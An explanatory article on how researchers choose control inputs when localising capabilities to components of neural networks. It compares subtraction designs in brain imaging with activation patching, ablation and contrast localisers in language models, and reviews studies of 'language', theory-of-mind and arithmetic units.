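# Choosing control inputs for localising capabilities to components of neural networks

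## What is a control input, and why is one needed?

Localising a capability means finding which components of a neural network it depends on. A capability is anything the network can do that a test can score, such as recalling a fact, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, or tracking what a character in a story wrongly believes. A component is any part that a researcher can single out, from a whole layer down to one number. Nearly all localisation methods compare how the network runs on two kinds of input. A target input engages the capability. A control input should match the target in every other respect, but either not engage the capability or engage it but have a different answer. Researchers treat any difference between the two runs as evidence of where the capability is located, so a badly chosen control will lead them to the wrong components.

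Recording a network on target inputs alone reveals little about which components are responsible for a capability. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". Suppose a researcher records the whole network while it processes this prompt, hoping to find the units that recall the fact. Nearly all of the network's units are active. The prompt is in English, describes a location, and concerns a particular landmark, and the recorded values reflect all of this at once. A large value could be related to the Colosseum or to English prepositions.

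Current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers, or blocks. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one, the list of numbers that represents it. The embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. An attention head moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so that information about "Colosseum" can reach the position of "in", where the model predicts the next word. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. A unit is one coordinate of such a vector, for example one of the 4,096 numbers that a block in a mid-sized model outputs per token, and its activation is its value on a given input. A logit is the raw score that the model gives to a candidate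 for the next token, so "Rome" is the model's top prediction if it has the highest logit.

The same model can then be run on "The Louvre is in", and one recording subtracted from the other. Both prompts are in English and state a location, so the units that handle those properties should have about the same activity in both and cancel. The remaining difference relates to the two landmarks. Heimersheim and Nanda also suggest the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" as a control, which keeps the landmark the same and leaves a difference related to language. The Louvre is an imperfect control for the city because the Colosseum is ancient and the Louvre is a museum. A unit that responds to ancient buildings will still show a difference after the subtraction, as will the units that lead to "Rome". A property like this, which differs between target and control but is not the capability under study,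 is a confound.

### Subtraction in psychology and brain imaging

The reasoning is much older than neural networks. Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015), in *Donders is dead*, trace it to Franciscus Donders, who in the 1860s timed people on a simple reaction and on one that required a choice, and took the difference as the time spent choosing. Brain imaging researchers apply the same subtraction to maps of activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in tens of thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. Participants do two tasks with similar stimuli and responses, such as a button press, and researchers look for voxels that respond more during one of them. According to the primer *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (2025), using several different controls instead of one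 gives more confidence that the response is specific.

*New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language* (Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues, 2010) describes a trade-off between the strictness of a control and the strength of the signal. Clinical researchers who map a patient's language areas before surgery have often compared a task such as reading a short text with looking at a cross. This contrast gives a strong signal, but the tasks differ in much besides language, so the map probably includes regions with other functions. Fedorenko and colleagues wanted a narrower contrast that would still be detectable in one person's brain. They compared sentences, such as THE DOG CHASED THE CAT ALL DAY LONG, with lists of pronounceable non-words, such as BOKER DESH HE THE DRILES LER CICE FRISTY'S. Participants have to read and sound out both, and the team matched their low-level properties, but only the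 sentences require participants to retrieve word meanings and work out a structure. The contrast therefore targets word meaning and sentence structure together and cannot separate them. In a preliminary attempt to separate them, the experiments also included scrambled sentences and "jabberwocky", in which non-words replace the content words of a sentence.

Thirty-seven people took part across three experiments, and much of the design served to check the control. In experiment 1, participants simply read. Sentences are more interesting than gibberish, so part of the difference in response might have come from attention. Experiment 2 added a memory test after each item, asking whether a given word or non-word had just appeared. Non-words are harder to remember, so any effect of attention should now favour them, yet the maps from the two experiments looked alike. In experiment 3, participants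 heard some items and read others, because a region that handles meaning should respond to both. The team identified 13 candidate regions, each present in at least 80% of participants, using a procedure that takes 15 to 20 minutes of scanning. Researchers call such a procedure a localiser, meaning a fixed set of target and control inputs used to select the responsive parts, voxels in a brain or units in a network, for further study.

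### Pure insertion

Subtraction depends on the assumption that adding one process to a task leaves the other processes unchanged, which psychologists call pure insertion. In *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, Friston, Price and colleagues (1996) argued that this assumption does not hold for brains. They studied object naming, which involves recognising an object and retrieving the sound of its name. They used a factorial design, which combines the processes so as to show the effect of each with and without the other. Part of the temporal lobe responded when people recognised objects. Retrieving a name did not activate this region by itself, but retrieving the name of a recognised object strongly changed the region's response to that object.

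Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Let the region's response be:

| | No name retrieved | Name retrieved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No object recognised | 10 | 10 |
| Object recognised | 14 | 20 |

A researcher who studies name retrieval without objects subtracts 10 from 10 and concludes that the region has no part in it. Another, who subtracts recognition from naming, gets 6 and concludes that the region retrieves names. In symbols, let *x* be 1 when the participant recognises an object and *y* be 1 when the participant retrieves a name, and 0 otherwise. The response is

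*R* = *b* + *px* + *qy* + *rxy*

and pure insertion is the claim that *r* = 0. Here *b* = 10, *p* = 4, *q* = 0 and *r* = 6. Subtracting the left column from the right gives *q* in the top row and *q* + *r* in the bottom one. Neither subtraction alone can reveal *r*, the interaction; that takes all four cells.

Friston (1998), in *Imaging neuroscience*, describes a hypothetical case closer to the language localiser. Suppose a visual region responds more to words than to strings of false letters, and researchers name it the "word-form area". The region may respond to any string of letters, while higher areas that retrieve the sound of a word amplify that response. Without input from the higher areas, the region might no longer distinguish words from non-words. It would still be necessary for reading, but "word-form area" would be the wrong name for it. A contrast between sentences and non-words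 does not rule out the same arrangement.

Interactions and confounds need different remedies. Better matching can remove a confound, though this is hard for complicated abilities. *Mind the gap* (2014), a paper on creativity research, gives the example of solving a problem by sudden insight or by analysis, two conditions that differ in several mental operations at once. An interaction can remain even when the matching is perfect, because the one process that the researcher adds may change what the others do. There is no more reason to expect pure insertion in a transformer than in a brain. An MLP applies a non-linear function to the whole vector at a position, so what one process adds to the residual stream changes how the MLP responds to what another adds.

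### The quarrel over functional localisers

The objection returned ten years later, in a single issue of *NeuroImage*. In *A critique of functional localizers*, Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues (2006) described a localiser as a few cells removed from a factorial design. The researcher contrasts faces with objects in one scan, studies the effect of interest in another, and does not see how the two combine. They argued that this sometimes gives a biased account of which parts of the brain do what.

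*Divide and conquer* (Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher, 2006) defended the use of localisers. Brains differ in shape, and the region that prefers faces lies in a slightly different place in each, so averaging people at fixed coordinates mixes its response with those of neighbouring regions. A localiser first finds the region in each person. It also narrows the search from tens of thousands of voxels to a handful of regions, which makes small effects detectable. And it separates the data used to find a region from the data used to test it. Otherwise, a researcher can search for the voxel that shows the predicted effect and then present its response as confirmation, even though part of that response is noise.

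In their example of good practice, Epstein and Kanwisher located a brain region by its stronger response to scenes than to faces or single objects. That contrast didn't show which property of scenes the region responded to. Epstein and Kanwisher then showed people furnished rooms, the same rooms empty, and the furniture alone in random arrangements. The region responded as strongly to the empty rooms as to the furnished ones, so spatial layout alone could account for the response.

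Friston and Henson (2006), in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, disagreed. They replied that statistical power depends on how many voxels one searches, and that one can restrict the search just as well in a whole-brain analysis. They also argued that examining a single region cannot show specificity, because the same response may occur in places that nobody examined. For example, the contrast of faces with objects turns up several regions besides the best-known one. Their main complaint was that a separate localiser assumes a region's preference stays the same whatever the task. If people see faces and objects during a memory task in the localiser, and do something else in the main experiment, the two scans may engage different functions, and the design cannot test whether they do.

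The two sides disagree less about the statistics than they seem to. Both accept that one cannot use an effect to select voxels and then measure the size of that effect in the same data. The objection about context is harder to answer. Saxe and colleagues cite evidence that these regions stay in the same place across scanning sessions, but this doesn't show that they would do so across tasks. Four years later, Fedorenko and colleagues compared passive reading with a memory test, which is a more relevant check because it changes the task and keeps the contrast.

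Part of this debate does not apply to neural networks. Unit 2,017 of layer 12 is the same unit every time a given model runs, so nobody needs a localiser to find it again (though the number does not identify a matching unit in a separately trained model). Researchers also don't have to choose between one region and the whole network, because scoring every unit takes little compute. The objection about context still applies. The advice about independent data does too, because a model with 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer has 131,072 units, and some will differ between conditions by chance over a few dozen inputs.

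### Two jobs for a control in a network

A localiser works in a network much as it does in a brain scanner. The researcher runs the model on many target and control inputs and records each unit's activation. Each unit's score is its average activation on the targets minus its average on the controls, usually relative to the spread of the values. The researcher then selects the units with the highest scores. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) builds on work by AlKhamissi and colleagues, who applied the language localiser to language models in this way.

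All of this is observation of an undisturbed model, so it doesn't show whether a unit that responds differently to targets and controls affects the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a parallel from human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. A localiser therefore supplies candidates, and a further experiment has to show whether the capability depends on them.

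Activation patching, the other family of methods, intervenes from the start. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and stores the output of one component, such as the MLP in layer 10. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replaces that MLP's output with the stored one, and lets the remaining layers run. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the one for "Rome" falls, the MLP's output carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Repeating this for each layer or attention head shows which components carry such information.

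In patching, the control supplies the replacement values, so it has different requirements from a localiser's control. A localiser can average over sentences and non-word lists that share no words, but a patch goes into a particular place in a particular run. The target and control inputs should therefore line up token by token, or the researcher has to decide which positions correspond. Researchers usually call the target the clean input and the control the corrupted input, which they make by replacing words or adding noise.

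### Ablation

Ablation means replacing a component's activation to see what breaks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) gives an example: if setting a neuron to zero leaves a model unable to recall a country's capital, then the neuron played a role in recalling capitals. The result doesn't show what that role was. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ablation harms the answer if the activation matters for anything the prompt involves, including the fact that it is in English. Some units are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties, and ablating one removes all its functions together.

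The replacement value is also a kind of control. Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, mean ablation with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation with its activation from a run on another input. Suppose a unit's activation is 6.5 on the Colosseum prompt, 6.1 on the Louvre prompt and 6.0 on average over English text. Zero ablation removes the whole 6.5, most of which is unrelated to landmarks. Mean ablation removes 0.5, the difference between this prompt and average text. Resample ablation with the Louvre prompt removes 0.4, the difference between the two landmark prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning for a network, but they generally recommend activations from a second prompt because these allow a more precise comparison and tend to keep the network closer to its normal states.

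Resample ablation is activation patching from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and it tests whether the clean activation was necessary for the answer. Denoising patches a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Even with the same two prompts, the two directions can pick out different components. If component C produces the answer only when A and B both supply the right signal, noising either A or B breaks the answer, so noising finds them both. Denoising A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted. If either signal is enough for C, noising A or B alone misses them both, while denoising finds them.

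### What a network allows that a brain does not

Researchers can measure and manipulate a neural network much more precisely than neuroscientists can a brain. A single voxel averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, as Saxe and colleagues note, and Fedorenko and colleagues' scanner took one image every two seconds. A researcher who has a network's weights can read every activation. The same input also gives the same activations on each run, apart from rounding, whereas a person may respond differently to a sentence on a second reading. Any larger difference between two runs must therefore come from the inputs or the intervention, not from fatigue or wandering attention. Most importantly, the researcher can ablate any unit, alone or with others, and restore it afterwards. Friston's hypothetical test of the word-form area would have required magnetic stimulation of a person's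 cortex. In a network, the researcher can ablate the components in earlier layers that might be increasing a unit's response, then run the contrast again.

Access to a network's components does not show what each one does, however. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) criticise many studies for stopping once they have located something with a causal effect. They cite work on factual recall, where locating the MLP layers that carry a fact did not guarantee that changing those layers would edit the fact successfully.

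Networks also resemble brains in that they can compensate for damage. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a song region disrupted singing immediately, but the birds recovered from the deficits caused by permanent lesions to it. In language models, later components can partly make up for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies with the input. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one measurement in which later components restored about 70% of the lost contribution to the logits. If a head normally adds 1.0 to the logit for "Rome", ablating it would then lower the logit by only 0.3, making the head's contribution appear smaller than it is.

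## What does a nonsense control find?

A nonsense control keeps the outward form of language but removes the meaning and most of the structure. For example, Fedorenko and colleagues contrasted sentences with lists of non-words in a brain scanner. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of materials to 18 language models to test whether the units that respond most strongly to sentences are ones the models need for language.

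### From sentences to a list of units

The materials are 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words. One sentence is "to the directors the problem appeared a matter of intrigue or diplomacy", and one string begins "ot momp vo detlerence frot mogs". The model processes each item separately, and the researchers record the residual stream at the item's last token after every transformer block. Only the last position can reflect the whole item, because information moves only from earlier positions to later ones. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 blocks, each of which outputs 4,096 numbers per token, so each item yields 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 activations.

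The next step is to take the magnitude of each activation, meaning its absolute value, as Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) spell out in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, which follows the same procedure. Each unit now has 240 magnitudes for sentences and 240 for non-words. Its score is the *t* statistic from Welch's test:

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

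Here *m*₁ is the unit's mean magnitude on sentences, *s*₁ the standard deviation and *n*₁ the number of sentences; *m*₂, *s*₂ and *n*₂ are the same for non-words. Welch's version of the test allows the two conditions to have different spreads. Researchers normally use *t* to judge whether a difference could be due to chance, but here it only ranks the units. AlKhamissi and colleagues keep the top 1%, which is 1,310 units in LLaMA-3-8B, and call them the model's language network. Keeping a fixed percentage always selects some units, however small their *t* values, so the selection alone is not evidence that a model has specialised units.

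Two details of the procedure affect what the list contains. Common words are usually one token each, but a tokeniser splits a non-word such as "detlerence" into several. To keep the lengths similar, AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every item to at most 12 tokens. The model therefore receives most of a sentence but perhaps only half of a non-word string, which may end partway through a non-word. A unit that responds to the ends of words could get a high score for that reason alone. The units are also not fully independent, because each block adds to the residual stream. Much of coordinate 2,017 after layer 12 is still there after layer 13, so the top 1% may include one coordinate at many successive layers.

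### What gives a unit a high score

With 240 items in each condition, the ranking depends only on the difference between the two means relative to the spread. Four invented units show the consequences:

| Unit | Mean magnitude, sentences | Mean magnitude, non-words | Standard deviation in each | *t* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 11.0 |
| B | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| C | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −11.0 |
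| D | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Unit A's difference between conditions is a tenth of unit B's, yet its score is four times as high because its activation hardly varies within a condition. If B feeds strongly into later layers, it may affect the output far more than A does. Unit C distinguishes the conditions as reliably as A but responds more to non-words. The one-sided selection therefore excludes C, even if the model uses it to detect unfamiliar words. Suppose unit D has activations near +2 on sentences and near −2 on non-words. It separates the two almost perfectly, but taking magnitudes hides the difference because both are near 2.

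The formula for the *t* score doesn't include the model's output. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters using subject-verb agreement, where many neurons may respond differently to "keys" and "key" without affecting whether the model chooses "are" or "is". The paper's own score multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation by a gradient, which estimates how much the output would change if that activation changed. The *t* score has a counterpart to the activation difference but not to the gradient. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* reports that, with other contrasts, ablating low-scoring units sometimes did more damage than ablating top-scoring ones.

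Outlier dimensions, which are coordinates of the last layer with extreme activations on most inputs, complicate the matter further. They raise the probability of frequent words, and ablating very few of them significantly affects a model's performance (*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, 2025). A large activation alone doesn't give such a unit a high *t*. But sentences contain many more frequent words than non-word strings do, so an outlier dimension's activation could well differ between the conditions. It would then enter the list and could account for much of the damage when researchers ablate the listed units.

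Kryvosheieva and colleagues checked for a related problem in their contrast between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They took only grammatical sentences, randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and ran the selection on two separate sets. The two lists of selected units overlapped by about 1%, while lists from real contrasts overlapped by 63% to 95%. Units therefore don't score highly just because they are extreme or variable. The check can't rule out an outlier unit that does respond differently to the two conditions, which is the more likely problem when the control is nonsense.

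### Ablating the selected units

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested ten of the models on three benchmarks that they had not used to select the units. SyntaxGym has 30 sets of syntax tests. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and the model should give the acceptable sentence in each pair the higher probability. GLUE has eight tasks that test broader understanding, such as judging whether a review is positive. For comparison, the team ablated the same number of units drawn at random from the rest of the model, and averaged the results of three draws.

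Ablating the top 0.125% of units lowered performance with Cohen's *d* of 0.8, against 0.1 for random units. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. In more familiar terms, the average score over all ten models and three benchmarks fell from 73.3% to 61.0%, while random ablation cost 0.3 points. Ablating the top 1% brought the average down to 44.8%. The averages conceal large differences between models, as five of them show:

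| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% ablated | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% ablated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 77.7 | 54.9 | 41.0 | 76.0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |

In Gemma-2B, 0.125% of the units is 46, and ablating them lowered BLiMP accuracy from 81% to 56%, where chance is 50%. In LLaMA-3.1-8B it is 163, and ablating them lowered BLiMP accuracy by about 2 points and left SyntaxGym accuracy unchanged. Ablating 1% lowered every model's average accuracy by about 13 points or more, so the selected units matter more than randomly chosen ones.

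Random units are an easy comparison to beat, though. If a model depends heavily on a small number of units, a random draw will usually miss them, and any selection method that tends to include them will look successful. This seems to happen in Gemma-2B. Ablating a random 0.5% of its units left its SyntaxGym score at 80%, but ablating a random 1% lowered it to 66%, probably because at least one of the three draws included some of the important units.

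The damage also varied by task. Within GLUE, scores fell much more for judging whether a sentence is acceptable and classifying sentiment than for deciding whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) or working out what a pronoun refers to (WNLI). AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the less affected tasks may rely on units that are not specific to language. That would be odd for WNLI, which requires understanding a sentence. A simpler explanation is that some models' scores were already low and had little room to fall. GPT2-Large averaged only 45% on GLUE before any ablation.

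Before ablation, all five models in the sample continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". After the 1% ablation, Mistral-7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" and LLaMA-3.1-8B produced "of An O of An O of". With random units ablated, four models still gave the usual ending and Gemma-2B changed the dog to a lamb. The broken continuations have no sensible word order, whereas a model that had lost only its knowledge of agreement might write "the foxes jumps".

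### Responses to other kinds of input

The team also measured how the selected units respond to inputs that played no part in selecting them. These included new sentences and new non-words, along with two intermediate conditions from the brain studies:

| Condition | Example | Real content words | Sentence structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences | THE SPEECH THAT THE POLITICIAN PREPARED WAS TOO LONG | yes | yes |
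| Scrambled words | IN BECAUSE NEW ROBBERY SOON EVERY ANGRY DIRECTIONS | yes | no |
| Jabberwocky | AFTER THE BONTER MELIVERED THE PERLEN | no | yes |
| Non-words | WAS DURING CUSARIST FICK PRELL PRONT THE POME | no | no |

The human language areas respond most strongly to sentences, less to scrambled words and to Jabberwocky, and least to non-words. The units that AlKhamissi and colleagues selected have a similar profile, and random units do not. The selected units also respond more strongly to new sentences than to new non-words, which confirms that the selection was not fitted to particular items. The responses to scrambled words and Jabberwocky are more informative, because they indicate that both familiar words and sentence structure contribute (a later section treats the four conditions as a factorial design). But the profile is an average over all the selected units, so it would look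 much the same whether every unit responded to both properties or half responded to words and half to structure.

The selected units also responded less to arithmetic equations, C++ code and random characters than to sentences with the same number of tokens. This rules out some broad explanations, such as that the units respond to any input with a regular structure, since code is also highly structured. It doesn't show that the model can do arithmetic without these units, because the response profile involves no ablation, and a unit with a small activation on equations may still be necessary for solving them.

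Equations differ from sentences in their symbols as well as in the ability they require. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, point out that AlKhamissi and colleagues did not test whether their results hold across input formats. Kisako and colleagues gave models the same calculation in numerals and in words, and looked for the circuit behind each, meaning the subset of components and connections that reproduces the behaviour. The two circuits were similar. Asking a model to spell out the same expression instead of calculating it gave a different circuit. This supports a separation between arithmetic and language more directly than a weak response to equations does, because the two tasks share an input format.

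### Why researchers use nonsense

Contrasting sentences with nonsense produces a large signal. Brain researchers still use this contrast, and *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* describes a version that finds a person's language areas in a few minutes. In a model, a large difference means that a few hundred items are enough to rank more than a hundred thousand units. The materials already exist, and the same set works for any model that accepts text, because researchers don't have to find sentences on which a particular model gives the right answer.

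Using the same materials also lets researchers compare models with brains. AlKhamissi and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict fMRI responses to sentences from the activations of the selected units. With only about 0.03% or 0.06% of the model's units, the selected ones predicted brain activity better than random ones on both datasets. At 1%, the selected units had no significant advantage on either dataset in a permutation test. A thousand random units probably carry enough information about a sentence to predict the brain's response without having any special role in language. The comparison with brains is therefore better evidence for the few highest-ranked units than for the full 1% that the team calls the language network.

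The drawback of the large signal is that it comes from everything that distinguishes a sentence from nonsense. Even in people, the contrast can't separate word meaning from sentence structure, and *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* describes the brain regions identified by the contrast as sensitive to both. People see and sound out letters in both conditions, but a language model receives tokens instead of letters, so the perceptual match is weaker. A sentence and a non-word string differ in which tokens they contain, how common those tokens are, how many of them make up a word, and how well the model can predict the next one. A high-scoring unit may respond to any of these differences.

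Kryvosheieva and colleagues used the same *t* score with a much narrower control. For each of BLiMP's 67 phenomena, they contrasted grammatical sentences with minimally different ungrammatical ones and selected the top 1% of units. No unit in any of their seven models was selected for all 67 phenomena, although one unit in Gemma was selected for 52. Different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement, shared many units, but other phenomena shared hardly any. If grammar depends on many partly separate groups of units, a nonsense control can at best identify a mixture of them.

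Ablating the units selected by the narrower, grammatical contrast also lowered accuracy less. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy on held-out pairs fell by 7.6%, against 1.7% for random units. Both teams tested Mistral-7B-v0.3 on BLiMP with 1% of units ablated. Ablating the units from the nonsense contrast lowered accuracy by 21.6 points, and ablating those from the grammatical contrast lowered it by 12.7 on average. On this comparison, the nonsense control is better at finding units that a model needs, but the larger drop is not evidence that those units are more closely linked to grammar, because a model that can no longer process text will fail any test, including one of grammar.

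### Are they language units?

AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with the brain fails here. People with damage confined to the language areas can lose much of their language and still do arithmetic, reason, and work out what others believe. But according to the paper, a model whose language units are ablated cannot understand its input, so it cannot do any task given in words. The paper attributes this difference to the models receiving only language.

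A news item from EPFL, the Swiss university where part of the team works, quotes a more optimistic remark that the damaged model "could probably still work well on everything else". The speaker added that the team had not tested this. The two statements are compatible if "everything else" means tasks without text, such as recognising objects in a model that also accepts images. For a model that accepts only text, they don't settle whether the ablated units merely let the model read its input or support every kind of prediction. Ablating either kind would make all verbal tasks fail, so an intact ability to reason would go undetected if the model could no longer read the problem.

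The results of Han and colleagues make it harder to blame the text input alone. In six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, they selected the top 0.1% of MLP neurons for each of 46 tasks, using pairs of prompts that differ by a small change that reverses the answer. Ablating the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% on average, but lowered it by less than 0.5% on formal, physical and social reasoning tasks, many of which were in ordinary English. The damaged models made errors of syntax and word form but could mostly still reason, which is closer to what happens in people with aphasia.

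The two studies differ in more than the control, so one can't attribute the whole difference in their results to replacing nonsense with minimal pairs. Han and colleagues used larger models, individual MLP neurons instead of residual stream coordinates, and a score that includes the effect on the output. Their main ablation was also milder, because it replaced each activation with its value on the other prompt of the pair, though zeros and averages gave similar results. But their experiment shows that a text-only model can lose some of its grammar and still solve problems given in words, so ablating language components need not cause a total collapse.

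The name "language units" therefore accurately describes how AlKhamissi and colleagues selected these units, which respond more to sentences than to non-words. It is too specific as a claim about function, because neither the broken text nor the benchmark scores distinguish a loss of language from a general failure to process text. To show that the units serve language specifically, researchers would have to find tasks that the damaged model can still do. Equations and code are obvious candidates, because the selected units respond less to them and a model can complete them without reading an English sentence.

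## Can a matched task isolate reasoning or social inference?

Instead of nonsense, the control can be meaningful text that differs from the target only in the mental operation it requires. Comparing responses to the two should then cancel out word recognition and parsing, leaving the units involved in reasoning or in working out what somebody believes. Brain researchers have localised both abilities this way, using short texts that a language model can also process.

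### Two contrasts from brain imaging

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. Its standard localiser has ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph stories. In one false-belief story, the Garcia family leaves a game because of rain when the score is 3-3. The rain stops while they are on the subway, and the game ends 5-3. The reader judges whether the family arrives home believing that the score is 5-3. In the false-photograph stories, a photograph, map or text is out of date. One story describes books from the early 1900s that record a country's economic success and were written just before a plague and a depression. The reader judges whether novels of that time portray the country as wealthy.

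Both stories require the reader to distinguish an old state of affairs from the current one, but only the first presents the old state as a person's belief. The match is imperfect because the Garcia story is also about people and its question contains the word "believing".

The other borrowed contrast is for the multiple demand network, a set of brain regions that respond more to hard tasks than to easy ones, whatever the task. For human participants, a hard question might be 18 + 5 and an easy one 4 + 2. AlKhamissi and colleagues made both harder for language models. Their 100 hard questions involve adding or subtracting two numbers between 100 and 200, as in "Solve 151 + 192?". Their 100 easy ones use numbers from 1 to 20, as in "Solve 7 + 15?".

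Both questions require arithmetic, so the activity of a unit that does the same work in both will cancel. In people, the remaining difference is mental effort. It is less clear what remains in a transformer, which does the same amount of computation for every token. The hard questions also contain larger numbers with more digits, and a unit may respond to those.

### Effects in some models but not others

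AlKhamissi and colleagues scored units as they had for language, except that they averaged each unit's activation over all the tokens in the prompt instead of taking it at the last token. They then ablated the top 1% of units in ten instruction-tuned models. They tested social inference with ToMi, a set of generated stories in which someone moves an object and the model has to say where a character thinks the object is. In 231 questions the character missed the move and has a false belief, and in 389 the character saw it. They tested the effect of ablating the arithmetic units on MATH, which has 4,914 four-option questions at five levels of difficulty.

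According to the paper, the localiser found specialised social units in four of the ten models and specialised reasoning units in three. Accuracy on the false-belief questions shows how much the models differed:

| Model | Intact | Social units ablated | Random units ablated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 81.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 78.8 | 62.8 | 72.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 |
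| LLaMA-2-13B | 63.6 | 49.4 | 59.9 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 10.0 | 9.5 | 16.9 |

In the first four models, ablating the social units lowered false-belief accuracy by 14 to 16 points, while ablating random units lowered it by 4 to 10. True-belief accuracy hardly changed in these models. This suggests that ablation did not simply bias them towards answering with the object's final location, which would have lowered false-belief accuracy but raised true-belief accuracy. In Phi-3.5-Mini, true-belief accuracy rose from 86% to 98% while false-belief accuracy collapsed, and ablating random units had almost the same effect. In Qwen2.5-3B, ablating random units had a far larger effect than ablating the selected ones. LLaMA-3.2-3B failed nearly all the false-belief questions before any ablation, so it had no working capability for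 the test to locate.

The MATH results are weaker. Guessing gives 25% accuracy, and three of the ten intact models scored below 30%. One of these was LLaMA-2-13B, which is among the paper's three positive cases although its accuracy only fell from 29.4% to 25.5%. The clearest case was Phi-3.5-Mini. Ablating the units lowered its accuracy from 40.3% to 32.1%, while ablating random units did not lower it. If the units dealt with difficulty, ablating them should have lowered accuracy more on harder questions. In Phi-3.5-Mini, accuracy fell by 14 points at the easiest level and by under 5 at the hardest, where the intact model was already close to guessing.

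### A larger test of the same localisers

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) then repeated the experiment on more and larger models in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. The team used the same stimuli and the same averaging over tokens. In each model they set the top 1% of units to zero, then the bottom 1%, then a random 1%, repeating the random draw 15 times.

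ToMi, OpenToM and FanToM tested whether models understand false beliefs. OpenToM's stories are more complex than ToMi's, and FanToM uses conversations that characters join and leave. MATH tested mathematics in text, and MathVista and MMStar tested the vision-language models on problems with images. Models had to generate the letter of the correct option, whereas the earlier experiment compared the probabilities of the answers.

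Ablating the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than the comparison ablations on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, ablating the bottom units lowered accuracy significantly more than ablating either the top or the random ones. On all three social benchmarks, ablating the arithmetic localiser's top units lowered accuracy more than ablating the social localiser's own units did.

The way the bottom units were selected makes their result less strange. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least activated units, but select them by the lowest *t*, which means large negative values. The activation of such a unit is reliably higher on easy sums than on hard ones, so the unit may well take part in arithmetic, for example by representing small numbers. The printed formula also uses signed activations, not magnitudes. A unit that averages −6 on hard questions and −2 on easy ones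 would therefore rank near the bottom, even though it responds more strongly to the hard questions. Units with *t* near zero would have been a better comparison group of uninvolved units.

This doesn't show that the localisers work, because ablating the top units also did no more harm than ablating random ones. MathVista and MMStar were tested on only five vision-language models, compared with 11 models for each of the other four benchmarks, so a small effect on those two could have gone undetected.

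### Possible reasons for the failure

Ten stories per condition is very few for ranking more than a hundred thousand units. Suppose a unit's mean differs between conditions by half a standard deviation. Its expected score is about 0.5 × √(*n*/2), where *n* is the number of items per condition, or 1.1 for ten items and 3.5 for 100. If most other units don't differ at all, the cut-off for the top 1% would be about 2.6 with ten items and 2.3 with 100. The unit would then reach the top 1% about one time in ten with ten items, and nearly nine times in ten with 100. AlKhamissi and colleagues noticed that their social units were scattered more widely across layers than their language or arithmetic units, and suggested the small number of stories as a reason.

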